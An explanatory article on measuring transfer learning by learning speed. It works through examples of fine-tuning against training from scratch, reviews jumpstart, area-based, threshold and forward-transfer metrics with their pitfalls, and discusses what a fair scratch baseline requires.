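# Transfer learning measured by learning speed: comparing reuse, fine-tuning and training from scratch

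## What transfer is and why it is judged by learning speed

In machine learning, transfer learning means using what a model learned on one task, the source task, to help it learn another, the target task. Any benefit has to appear on the target task. Transfer is often used when labelled data for the target task is scarce. For example, a hospital may have only a few dozen labelled scans, while millions of labelled photographs exist. A network trained to classify the photographs responds to edges, blobs and simple textures, and those responses may be useful for scans too.

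A model with earlier training may learn the target task faster than a model trained from scratch, at about the same pace, or more slowly. Researchers call transfer positive when the earlier training improves learning on the target task and negative when it worsens it. Either result holds only for a particular measure and amount of training.

### An example with thirty images

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) works through a small example. The source task is telling airplanes from automobiles, with 300 training photographs of each. The target task is telling cats from trucks, neither of which appears in the source task, with 15 photographs of each.

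The model is a small neural network with two parts. Most of its layers form the backbone, which turns a picture into a short list of numbers describing it. The last layer, the head, turns those numbers into an answer. Pretraining means training on the source task before the target data arrive. A head trained to separate airplanes from automobiles can't identify cats, so the network gets a new head for the target task. The remaining choice is what to do with the backbone.

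Training from scratch ignores the source task. All the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) start at random values and learn from the 30 target images alone. Head-only training keeps the pretrained backbone fixed and trains just the new head. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained backbone but trains everything. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters here. Birchfield made it about 30 times smaller for the backbone than for the head, reasoning that large updates from 30 images would wipe out what the backbone had learned from 600.

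Each approach was run with eight seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

| Approach | What learns from the 30 target images | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | all weights, from random values | 63.6% | 6.8 points |
| Head-only training | the new head | 69.5% | 1.0 points |
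| Fine-tuning | all weights, from pretrained values | 76.7% | 1.2 points |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the scratch network learned a little, but not reliably. A single lucky scratch run could easily have beaten the head-only average. Both pretrained approaches did better on average and varied far less between runs.

The amount of transfer depends heavily on the source. Birchfield repeated the head-only recipe with a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and got 98.1% from the same 30 target images. The comparison isn't clean, as Birchfield points out, because ImageNet includes cats and several kinds of vehicle, so the larger network had already been trained on classes very close to the target ones.

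Another option is to reuse source structure, which means keeping chosen parts of the source model available while new parts train. In the cat-and-truck case, a simple version would be to freeze most of the backbone and retrain only its last convolutional layer and the head, which Birchfield leaves as an exercise. The kept parts can also be whole modules, masks that mark which connections to use, or policies, the rules an agent uses to choose actions.

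### What an end score leaves out

The three accuracies in the table are end scores, which measure how well each network did once training had stopped but not how quickly it got there. The scratch network might have caught up with ten times as many training steps, or with 300 images instead of 30, or it might never have caught up. The 13-point gap between scratch and fine-tuning is consistent with all three possibilities, which would lead an engineer to quite different decisions. End scores can also hide transfer. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, note that two learners can reach the same final performance after very different amounts of experience, in which case the end score shows no transfer and the difference in experience goes unnoticed.

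Learning speed matters most plainly in reinforcement learning, Taylor and Stone's field. A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions and learns from a reward signal, which often comes late, and is never told the correct action. It gets data only by acting, so learning slowly means nearly the same thing as needing a lot of data. Taylor and Stone therefore describe the aim of transfer as learning the target task faster than without it. Many agents have two trained components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect, and a designer can transfer either or both.

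Measuring learning speed requires a learning curve, a term with two meanings. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, distinguish curves that plot performance against training iterations from curves that plot it against the number of training examples. A single run is enough for a curve over training steps, with the network tested periodically as it trains. A curve over target examples takes more computation, because each point requires separate training runs on a set of that size, averaged over different random splits of the data.

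In the cat-and-truck case, a curve over steps would show how accuracy climbs as the network repeatedly goes over the same 30 images. A curve over examples would come from repeating the whole experiment with 10, 30 and 100 images. The two curves can give different results. A pretrained network might need a tenth as many steps as one trained from scratch but just as many images, which would save computing time but not reduce the labels needed.

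A couple of measured points may not show the shape of a learning curve, because some curves are irregular. Yan and colleagues collected curves over training-set size for 32 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tabular, and found about 15% of the curves significantly ill-behaved, meaning that performance got worse somewhere as data were added or that the gains did not shrink steadily, as they usually do. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, still prefer to plot curves against the number of training examples, because they consider curves over training steps chaotic by comparison.

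Millinghoffer and colleagues also offer a compact way to think about what transfer can do to a curve. They model performance after *n* target examples as

$$c - \exp(b - a\,n)$$

where *c* is the ceiling that performance approaches, *a* sets how much each example contributes, and *b* sets how far from the ceiling the learner begins. Then they add the examples from other tasks, *m* of them, with a weight of their own:

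$$c - \exp(b - a\,n - a'\,m)$$

The algebra gives the added term a plain meaning: one example from elsewhere is worth *a′/a* target examples. If that ratio were 0.01, a hundred outside examples would save the learner one target example, and a negative ratio would mean that outside data cost target examples. In this form outside data act as a head start, sliding the whole curve to the left. Transfer could also raise *a*, so that each target example teaches more, or change the ceiling *c*. (Their own experiments trained 244 drug-target prediction tasks together in one network, not one after another, so the formula carries over to source-then-target training only by analogy.)

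Earlier training can give a model a head start on a new task or make it learn that task faster, and an experiment can separate the two effects. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) fits one coefficient for each effect to models trained on one difficulty level and then on another. For transfer from easier to harder levels, both effects grew as the share of source training rose from 20% to 100%. The speed coefficient, where values below 1 mean faster learning, fell from 0.83 to 0.45, while the head-start coefficient moved from −0.08 to −0.43. On the hardest targets, nearly all the change was in speed, with that coefficient falling from 0.85 to 0.36 while the head-start coefficient moved from −0.07 to −0.12. However, the learning curves begin at the first evaluation, 5% of the way through target training, so very rapid early learning could be mistaken for a head start.

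### The curve nobody sees

Transfer helped if a network learned a task better than the same network would have without the source task. Testing this requires training the network without the source task as well. If a fine-tuned network climbs from 50% to 75% accuracy in twenty steps, that alone doesn't show that transfer helped, because a fresh network might have done it in fifteen.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, wrote the condition down. Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *S* the source data, *T* the target data, and *R* the expected error on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

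$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

that is, when the algorithm does worse with the source data than with none. The important detail is that *A* is the same on both sides. It is tempting to compare a transfer method with the best available method that uses only target data, but this mixes up two questions. If a fine-tuned network loses to some entirely different classifier trained on the 30 images, the pretraining may have hurt, or a neural network may simply have been a poor choice for 30 images. *When to Transfer* (2025) uses the same comparison with the sign reversed, defining transfer gain as the error of target-only training minus the error after sharing data (and counting a gain of exactly zero as positive).

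Wang and colleagues point out that the same source can help or hurt depending on the amount of target data. With very few labelled target examples, the baseline is so weak that almost any source looks helpful. With plenty of them, the baseline is strong, and a source that differs only slightly from the target can make the result worse. Positive transfer measured with 30 images therefore may not hold with a different number.

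The inequality compares two numbers, whereas a claim about speed compares two learning curves, and there are several formulas for reducing those curves to one number. It also leaves "the same learner" undefined. A learning rate that suits a pretrained backbone may work very badly for random weights, and it's not obvious whether a fair baseline should use the same rate.

### Savings, from syllables to cockpits

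Psychologists were measuring learning speed long before there were networks to train. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to know how much of a memorised list survives once a person can no longer recite it. Asking for recall would give a blank. So he memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn the same lists again. His measure was the work saved, as a percentage:

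$$Q = \frac{100\,(L - W)}{L - 85}$$

Here *L* is the time in seconds taken to learn eight lists for the first time, *W* is the time taken to relearn them, and 85 seconds is his allowance for the recitations. Relearning after a day still saved about a third of the original work, and relearning after a month saved about a fifth. Even a list that seems completely forgotten can be faster to relearn.

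Ebbinghaus could compare the second learning of a list with the first, but this baseline is not available when the second task is new. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained five people to mark every word containing both *e* and *s* on printed pages, and tested them before and after on marking other kinds of words. Because taking a test is practice for taking it again, they also gave three of the tests twice to eight other people who had no training in between. These people took 5 to 14% less time on the second round but missed more words. Without this group, some of the trained group's speed-up would have looked like transfer.

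Thorndike and Woodworth found that the trained skill carried over poorly, even to very similar tasks, and that accuracy improved most where the new task shared a specific element with the old one, such as the letter *s*. But they measured how well people did after training, not how fast they then improved. Someone who could now learn the new task faster, but was not yet better at it, would have appeared to show no transfer.

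Pilot training made learning speed the main measure of transfer because an hour in the air costs more than an hour in a ground trainer. Williges, Roscoe and Williges (1972) observe in *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* that many early evaluations of trainers estimated the flight time saved without a control group, and so gave no objective measure of transfer. With a control group, one can divide the flight hours saved by the hours spent in the trainer. In a 1969 experiment they describe, 11 hours in a Link GAT-1 trainer cut the flight time needed from 45.5 hours to 34.5, a ratio of 1.00. A World War II trainer had a ratio of 0.82.

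A single ratio does not show how the benefit builds up. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1 trainer and counted the flight hours each needed to pass the final check.

| Trainer hours | Mean flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Saved per trainer hour | Saved per additional trainer hour |
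|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours of ground training accounted for most of the flight time saved. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that, at the prices of the time ($16 per trainer hour and $22 per flight hour), ground training stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hour.

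The averages cover only students who passed, and the timetable limited how early or late anyone could take the check. To get around the timetable limits, Povenmire and Roscoe fitted a line to each student's scores over the course and noted the flight hour at which it crossed the passing standard. The average savings barely changed (4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours), but results now varied so much between students that differences this large could easily have arisen by chance. Eleven hours in the GAT-1 also saved only about 7 flight hours, compared with 11 in 1969. Povenmire and Roscoe thought this could be chance too, though they suspected that instructors had by then lost patience with trainers that kept breaking down.

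## Turning two learning curves into a measure of transfer

A formula that reduces two learning curves to one number discards some of the information in them, so different formulas can lead to different conclusions about whether transfer helped. Taylor and Stone describe the five most common measures in reinforcement learning and find a fault in each.

In an invented example, two simulated robots learn to open a drawer, one starting with random weights and the other with weights from an earlier task. After each step of training, which might be 100,000 movements, an experimenter records how often each robot succeeds.

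| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate from scratch | 0 | .1 | .3 | .6 | .8 | .9 |
| Success rate with transfer | .3 | .5 | .6 | .65 | .7 | .7 |

The robot with transfer starts ahead but improves less, and the robot trained from scratch overtakes it shortly after step 3. In the formulas below, $p_{\text{tr}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{scr}}(t)$ are the success rates at step $t$ with transfer and from scratch, and $B$ is the training budget, here five steps.

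### Five measures and what each one misses

The jumpstart is the gap before any training on the target task:

$$p_{\text{tr}}(0) - p_{\text{scr}}(0) = .3 - 0 = +.3$$

Taylor and Stone object that jumpstart captures no learning on the target task. A robot that started at .3 and stayed there would have the same jumpstart as this one. Jumpstart also depends on how the old network connects to the new task, because a network with a new, random output layer begins by guessing, however useful its other layers are. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mittel, Munukutla and Yadav (2018) trained an agent on the video game Pong, copied all its weights except the last layer, and continued training on Breakout. They found no jumpstart in any of their four transfer set-ups, but in two of them the agent learned Breakout faster than one trained from scratch.

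At the other end of the curve is asymptotic performance, the level at which learning settles:

$$p_{\text{tr}}(B) - p_{\text{scr}}(B) = .7 - .9 = -.2$$

By this measure the transfer was negative. Taylor and Stone point out that it is often hard to tell when a learner has settled, and that waiting for it to do so may take far too long. In the example, the transfer curve is flat between steps 4 and 5, but the scratch curve is still climbing, so the eventual gap is probably wider than −.2. Taylor and Stone add that the amount of experience an agent needs usually matters more than how well it would do with unlimited experience.

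Total reward takes in the whole curve. It is the area under the curve, meaning everything the agent earns while it learns. Dividing by the length of the budget turns the total into an average:

$$A = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B p(t)\,dt$$

With only six measurements per robot, the trapezoid rule approximates the area under each learning curve by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the area below them. This gives the first and last scores half the weight of the others.

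$$A_{\text{scr}} = \frac{0 + .1 + .3 + .6 + .8 + .45}{5} = .45 \qquad A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{.15 + .5 + .6 + .65 + .7 + .35}{5} = .59$$

The transfer robot succeeded more often over the five steps. But if both robots train for ten steps and stay at their last measured level from step 5 on, the scratch robot has the higher average, .675 against .645. The two totals are equal at step 8.5, and the scratch robot's total is higher for any longer budget. Taylor and Stone note that, given enough time, an agent that quickly reaches a high level will earn less total reward than one that learns very slowly but settles slightly higher. They consider total reward most suitable for tasks with a well-defined duration.

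Areas on different tasks come in different units, and the transfer ratio tries to remove them:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{tr}} - A_{\text{scr}}}{A_{\text{scr}}} = \frac{.14}{.45} = .31$$

The transfer robot did 31% better over the budget. Taylor and Stone recommend the ratio only when both learners end at the same level or the task has a predetermined length, because otherwise it depends on how long the agents train, as the areas do. Another weakness of the ratio is that adding a constant to every reward changes it, although multiplying every reward by a constant does not. If the experimenter gives both robots one extra point per attempt, whatever they do, their areas become 1.45 and 1.59 and the ratio falls from .31 to .10, even though neither robot behaves differently.

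Subtracting a constant from the reward can distort the ratio more. If every attempt loses a point, the areas become −.55 from scratch and −.41 with transfer. The transfer robot is still ahead by .14, but the ratio is now .14 divided by −.55, or −.25, which looks like negative transfer. Rewards below zero are common. In *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Yang, Schukat and colleagues (2025) train a simulated cheetah whose reward is minus the difference between its speed and a target speed, so it can never earn more than zero. A transfer ratio computed on that task would have the wrong sign. Taylor and Stone hoped the ratio would catch on, but none of the papers they surveyed used it.

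The last of the five, time to threshold, measures speed most directly. For a chosen level of performance $\theta$, it is the first step at which the curve gets there:

$$\tau(\theta) = \min\{t : p(t) \ge \theta\}$$

The saving from transfer is $\tau_{\text{scr}}(\theta) - \tau_{\text{tr}}(\theta)$. To reach a success rate of .6, the scratch robot needs three steps and the transfer robot needs two, so transfer saves one step. The scratch robot reaches .8 in four steps, but the transfer robot never does. Taylor and Stone object that the result depends on the threshold, which someone has to choose, perhaps arbitrarily. Trying several thresholds gives a more representative picture, but the result is then a curve of times instead of a single number.

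| Threshold | Steps from scratch | Steps with transfer | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| .5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| .6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| .7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| .8 | 4 | not reached | – |
| .9 | 5 | not reached | – |

The table also depends on how often the experimenter tests the robots. They appear to tie at a score of .7, but a straight line between the scratch robot's scores at steps 3 and 4 crosses .7 at step 3.5, which would put that robot half a step ahead.

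Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) write in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a low threshold mostly measures how quickly an agent adapts, while one near the best possible score mostly measures how well it ends up performing. They say the same of another common measure, performance after a fixed amount of training. In the example, transfer leads by .6 to .3 at step 2, but training from scratch leads by .8 to .7 at step 4.

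Disagreements like these also occur in real experiments. Mittel and colleagues ran several copies of their Breakout agent in parallel, some on real Breakout frames and others on Pong frames that an image-translation network had redrawn to look like Breakout. No standard threshold existed, so they chose a score of 400.

| Copies on real frames : copies on translated frames | Epochs to reach a score of 400 | Total reward |
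|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no transfer) | 435 | 47,960 |
| 3:1 | 357 | 74,932 |
| 2:1 | 319 | 65,376 |
| 1:1 | 746 | 18,400 |
| 1:3 | 872 | 17,403 |

The 2:1 mixture ranks first by time to threshold and the 3:1 mixture by total reward. Mittel and colleagues report that every version eventually converged to the same performance, so comparing final scores would have shown no transfer, positive or negative, in any of them.

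### Curves that dip, cross or never arrive

Time to threshold works well if a curve rises through the threshold once and stays above it. Suppose the transfer robot had instead scored .3, .5, .6, .5, .55 and .7. It first reaches .6 at step 2, one step before the scratch robot, but then drops below .6 until step 5, two steps after the scratch robot reached it. Its average over the budget is .53 against .45, so the dip affects the area much less than the time to threshold.

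Such dips do happen during transfer. Yang and colleagues replayed action sequences from earlier policies at the start of each episode on a new task, gradually handing control to the learning agent. On some tasks performance dropped briefly early on, which they attribute to the handover. If the threshold were set just below the level of the replayed sequences, those agents would have a very short time to threshold, even though they could not yet do the task themselves.

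Curves over the number of training examples can go backwards too. Yan and colleagues looked for this by comparing every pair of training-set sizes on a curve, not just neighbouring ones, and counting a reversal only if it was statistically significant over 25 repeated runs. On the 72 datasets they had selected most carefully, 9.9% of the curves got significantly worse somewhere as data were added. They separate two patterns:

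- Peaking means that the error falls, rises to a local peak and falls again (5.0% of curves).
- Dipping means that the error at some smaller training size is lower than at the largest one, with no recovery (6.1%).

These percentages need care because the tests could produce up to 5% false alarms, and the peaking figure is no higher than that. The differences between learning methods are much larger. Across all 265 datasets, 74.3% of the curves for TabNet (a neural network for tables) showed some form of ill behaviour, including gains that failed to shrink steadily, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary multilayer network and 1.5% for CatBoost (a method based on decision trees). All the methods ran with default settings, and Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's defaults suit large datasets and work badly on small ones. Rescaling the input features removed most of the multilayer network's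 problems. The curves come from single tasks on mostly tabular data, so the rates probably don't carry over to fine-tuned networks, but they are still a good reason to look at a curve before assuming it rises smoothly.

Dipping affects estimates of asymptotic performance as well as time to threshold. An estimate taken from the largest training set will understate the best performance a dipping learner achieved. Time to threshold can become ambiguous, because a model may reach 80% with 200 examples and fall below it again with 2,000. Fitting a smooth formula to the measurements and reading the crossing off the fitted curve, as Povenmire and Roscoe did with a straight line for their student pilots, gives a single answer, but it may be wrong. Yan and colleagues found that a standard four-parameter formula typically fitted curves with reversals more than ten times worse than curves without them.

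A curve that never reaches the threshold has no time to threshold, which complicates averaging across runs. Suppose ten scratch runs all reach .8 at step 4. Of ten transfer runs, four reach it at step 2 and six never do. Averaging only the successful runs gives 2 steps for transfer, which makes transfer look twice as fast as scratch despite the six failures. Counting each failure as the full limit of 5 steps gives an average of 3.8, still slightly better than scratch. The median transfer run, however, never reached the threshold. Any average of times to threshold should therefore be reported with the number of runs that failed to reach it.

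Even two well-behaved curves can cross, so an early comparison can favor the method that ends up behind. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of crossing curves in a related setting, choosing the best of several learning methods without training all of them on all the data. The standard shortcut is to train every method on a small sample, drop the worst performers, give the rest more data and repeat. This almost always found the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often among five whose curves crossed frequently. Likewise, an experimenter who stopped the drawer example at step 3 would wrongly choose the transfer robot for a job that allows ten steps.

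### The forward transfer score

The measure most benchmarks now use for agents that learn a series of tasks comes from Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*. Their benchmark has a simulated robot arm learn jobs such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a plug, one after another, with a million steps for each. They score performance as a success rate between 0 and 1, compute the average success over each task's million steps, and compare it with a reference agent that learned only that task:

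$$FT = \frac{A_{\text{tr}} - A_{\text{scr}}}{1 - A_{\text{scr}}}$$

The numerator is the area between the two curves. The denominator is the room left above the scratch curve, since a perfect agent that succeeded from the first step would have an area of 1. In the drawer example the score is

$$FT = \frac{.59 - .45}{1 - .45} = \frac{.14}{.55} = +.25$$

so transfer gained about a quarter of what it could possibly have gained. Measuring from the ceiling also solves the transfer ratio's problem with constants. If every reward goes up by one point, the best possible score goes up by one point too, and both differences in the formula stay the same. (Charging a point per attempt moves the ceiling to zero, which is why the transfer ratio became exactly −.25 in that case. It was the forward transfer score with its sign reversed.)

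The score cannot exceed 1, because no success rate can. It can go much further in the other direction. The worst possible transfer agent never succeeds and has an area of 0, which gives

$$FT_{\min} = -\frac{A_{\text{scr}}}{1 - A_{\text{scr}}}$$

The lowest possible score for the drawer is −.82. It would be −9 if the scratch curve had averaged .9, and −99 if it had averaged .99. The same loss in area also lowers the score more when the scratch average is higher. A loss of .10 gives −.18 against a scratch average of .45 and −2 against one of .95.

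This matters most when researchers average scores over many tasks, as they nearly always do. For example, nine of ten tasks might score +.25. On the tenth, an easy one, the scratch agent might average .95 and the transfer agent .75, for a score of −4. The overall average would be −.18, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that transfer usually hurt. Wołczyk and colleagues knew about part of this problem. The formula divides by zero when the scratch agent is perfect from the start, so they avoided trivial tasks, and they chose their 10 tasks from a set of 50 partly because these were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps. Researchers who use the formula on other tasks don't automatically get that protection.

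The length of the budget still matters as well. When both robots train to step 10 and stay at their last levels, the score becomes

$$FT = \frac{.645 - .675}{1 - .675} = \frac{-.03}{.325} = -.09$$

As the budget grows, the early lead counts for less, and the score approaches (.7 − .9)/(1 − .9) = −2. The same two robots can therefore have a forward transfer score anywhere from mildly positive to strongly negative, depending on when the experimenter stops. Wołczyk and colleagues fix the budget at a million steps, which makes the scores within their benchmark comparable but doesn't make them valid for other budgets.

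Their own results also show that the score depends on the whole training procedure, not only on how much two tasks have in common. They trained an agent on each of the ten tasks and then fine-tuned it on all ten, including the one it had just learned. Some of the scores for transfer from a task to itself were relatively small, although one would expect a task to be the best preparation for itself. This was mainly because the agent's replay buffer, its store of past experience, was emptied before the second round of training, so the agent had to collect that experience again. Forward transfer also varied more with the target task than with the source task. For instance, almost any earlier task helped the agent learn to pull out a plug.

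Wołczyk and colleagues used these pairwise scores to set a reference level. For each task in their 20-task sequence, they took the highest score achieved by fine-tuning from any single earlier task, then averaged these scores to get .46. They argue that an agent that remembered everything useful should do at least that well, and could do better by combining several earlier tasks.

### One name, several formulas

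Scores with the same name are often not comparable. "Transfer ratio" has at least three meanings. Taylor and Stone first define it in words as the transfer agent's total reward divided by the scratch agent's, which gives 1.31 for the drawer. A few pages later they give the formula used above, which subtracts the scratch area before dividing and gives .31, so the break-even point moves from 1 to 0. Mittel and colleagues use the plain ratio of total rewards, so their 3:1 mixture has a transfer ratio of 1.562, where the subtracting version would give .562. (Their ratio for the 1:3 mixture, .355, looks like a small slip, because the totals they list give .363.) Zhu and colleagues use the name for the ratio of final performances with and without transfer. For the drawer this is .7/.9, or .78, which indicates a loss where the other versions indicate a gain.

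"Forward transfer" is worse. Here is what six definitions give for the same two drawer curves.

| Where the definition comes from | What it computes | Drawer example |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | gain in area over the scratch curve, divided by the room above the scratch curve | +.25 |
| Powers and colleagues | performance before target training minus that of an untrained agent, rescaled | +4.3 |
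| Hu and colleagues | gain in area over a fixed reference of .5, divided by .5 | 0 |
| Kessler and colleagues | gain in area over the scratch curve, divided by the room above the transfer curve | +.34 |
| Yang and colleagues | gain in area over the scratch curve, divided by the gap between the scratch curve and the best curve seen | +1.00 |
| A variant that Pan and colleagues describe | performance after target training minus performance before it | +.40 |

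Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, wanted a benchmark that laboratories with modest computers could run. A proper scratch baseline for every task would have roughly doubled the computing, so they left it out and compared the agent, before it trains on a task, with a random agent on the same task. This is the jumpstart, which they label "zero-shot" forward transfer, and it has the same fault of not penalizing an agent that starts well and then learns slowly. They also divide by the best performance the agent ever reaches on the task and multiply by 10, so of two agents with the same start, the one that improves less gets the higher score. The drawer robot scores 10 × .3/.7, or 4.3, but it would have scored 7.5 if it had stalled at .4.

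Powers and colleagues' own results suggest that this is a practical problem. The methods scored between −.1 and .8 on a sequence of Atari games, but between −8.0 and 8.1 on simulated household tasks, where agents earned very little reward. They say that the measure means less when returns are that low.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Diffuser (CoD)*, start from the Continual World formula but set the scratch area to .5 for every task, and they estimate the transfer area from the first and last scores only. Put together, the two simplifications reduce the formula to

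$$FT = p_{\text{tr}}(0) + p_{\text{tr}}(B) - 1$$

For the drawer this is .3 + .7 − 1 = 0. The formula doesn't include a scratch agent, so the result can't show whether earlier training helped. A model that learns a hard task from 0 to .4, where a scratch agent would have stayed at 0, gets −.6. Hu and colleagues report .89 for their own method on the ten Continual World tasks. If the formula was applied as written, the success rates before and after training on each task added up to 1.89 on average, so the model must already have succeeded at least 89% of the time, on average, on tasks it hadn't yet trained on. That is surprisingly high, and the table may have been calculated differently. Either way, comparing the .89 with the reference level of .46 from Wołczyk and colleagues doesn't show that the newer method transfers twice as well.

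*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) divides by the area above the transfer curve, whereas the Continual World formula divides by the area above the scratch curve. Its score therefore can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit. An agent with an area of .95, against .45 from scratch, would score 10, compared with .91 under the Continual World formula. This may only be a misprint, since the formula is in an appendix and two of the people who wrote *Continual World* also worked on this paper. If Kessler and colleagues computed the score this way, it could help explain why one of their agents scored .49 with a standard deviation of .83 over 20 runs, since a few runs with areas close to 1 would have very large scores.

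Yang and colleagues score agents by reward, which, unlike a success rate, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the 1 in the denominator no longer represents a perfect agent. They replace it with the largest area among the training curves, and they add a constant to every score to keep the areas from going negative. The constant makes no difference because the numerator and denominator are both differences between areas, so it cancels in each. The choice of ceiling matters much more because, with one target task, as in the drawer example, the transfer curve sets the ceiling whenever transfer helps, and any gain gives a perfect score of 1. The measure still has no lower limit. On the simulated cheetah, four of the five comparison methods scored between −3.25 and −4.49, while Yang and colleagues' own method scored +0.25. The ranking is probably reliable, but −4.49 isn't an amount of harm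 that can be compared with a score on another task.

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the area-based formula of Wołczyk and colleagues as standard and warns against confusing it with zero-shot scores or before-and-after differences. The before-and-after difference is especially misleading for transfer. It gives the drawer robot .7 − .3 = .4, and a bigger head start would lower that score. The scratch robot, with no earlier training, would get .9.

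The standard formula has two versions when there are several tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues divide the sum of the scores by the number of tasks, including the first, which has no earlier task to benefit from. Pan and colleagues leave the first task out. With three tasks scoring 0, .3 and .3, the averages are .2 and .3. On a sequence of twenty tasks the difference is only about 5%, but that can reverse the order of two similar methods in a table that mixes the two versions.

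### Which measures to report together

Taylor and Stone doubt that any single measure can rank transfer methods, and recommend reporting several, since a method may do better on some and worse on others. They also warn that none of their five measures allows fair comparisons between different domains. Dividing an agent's benefit from transfer by the benefit human learners get on the same tasks would give a score that is easy to manipulate, they show. When people find the target task easy, they gain almost nothing from earlier practice, so a machine for which the task is hard can get a high score while performing terribly.

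The most useful thing to publish is the pair of curves, with the underlying scores, so that readers can calculate whatever they need. Beside it, four figures cover most of what the curves contain:

- the jumpstart, with a note on whether the model had a new output layer;
- both areas over a stated budget, and the forward transfer score computed from them;
- the final gap, with a note on whether either curve was still rising;
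- time to threshold at a low level and at a high one, with the number of runs that never got there.

For the drawer, such a report would give a jumpstart of +.3 and an average success of .59 against .45 over five steps, for a forward transfer score of +.25. It would also give a final gap of −.2, with the scratch curve still rising, and show that the transfer run reached a success rate of .6 one step sooner but never reached .8. It should include both averages (the areas under the curves) because a score of −2 alone could mean a serious failure on a hard task or a small loss on an easy one. It should also write out the formula for any score it names and state whether the time includes training on the source task.

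It also helps to choose the budget and thresholds before seeing the curves, because in this example stopping at step 3 would make transfer look good, while setting the threshold at .8 would make it look bad. The right choices depend on what the robot is for. If it has to start work after two steps of training, transfer is clearly better, since it doubles the success rate at that point. If there is time for ten steps, the robot trained from scratch will be better at opening drawers for as long as anyone uses it.

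## What a fair comparison with training from scratch requires

Every measure of transfer needs a scratch curve, and a badly trained scratch network makes almost any source task look useful. This happened in research on controlling robots from camera images. By 2022 several groups had pretrained large vision networks on photographs or on video of people handling objects, frozen them, and trained a small policy on top. They reported that this beat training from scratch. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, reran the imitation-learning experiments, in which a policy learns by copying demonstrations. They kept the original settings, except that they shifted each of the scratch network's training images slightly at random, so that it rarely saw exactly the same picture twice.

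| Task | Scratch, no shifts | Scratch, with shifts | Best of three pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand, turning a pen | 22.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Simulated hand, relocating a ball | 16.9% | 51.4% | 47.5% |
| Real robot arm, reaching | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Real robot arm, picking up | 25% | 55% | 35% |

Pretraining leads by 59 points on the pen task without the shifts, but by only 6.5 with them. On the ball task, adding the shifts turns a 31-point lead into a 4-point deficit, which is small enough to be chance. The last column also favors pretraining because it compares the best of three pretrained networks, chosen separately for each task, with a single network trained from scratch.

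The results also depended on the size of the target set: scratch policies were generally ahead with 100 demonstrations per task, while pretrained networks were slightly ahead with 10. Frozen networks still took less compute to train because their features can be computed once and stored, which made a training step nearly 90 times faster on the simulated hand.

### What the two arms should share

Random shifts are a form of augmentation, the practice of altering training examples in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. If only one arm gets augmentation, the comparison partly measures the effect of augmentation. Hansen and colleagues also fine-tuned the three pretrained networks on the simulated hand tasks, with and without shifts.

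| Starting point | Frozen | All weights trained, no shifts | All weights trained, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, pretrained on first-person video | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| PVR, pretrained on ImageNet | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP, pretrained on images of people handling objects | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| Random weights (a smaller network) | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

R3M leads the scratch network by 36 points when neither uses shifts and by 17 when both do. When only the scratch network uses them, R3M trails by 8. MVP got worse with fine-tuning, with or without shifts. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to its vision transformer architecture, which is known to be harder to optimise than the convolutional networks in the other two rows.

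A fair comparison must also use the same architecture. The scratch network here had four to six layers, whereas the pretrained ones were far larger, so these results don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with two image encoders of nearly equal size, a vision transformer and a convolutional ResNet, each once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, pretraining raised the transformer's success rate from 78.1% to 97.0% but lowered the ResNet's from 82.1% to 74.5%. Most of the ResNet's loss came from one group of ten tasks, where success fell from 72.8% to 37.0%.

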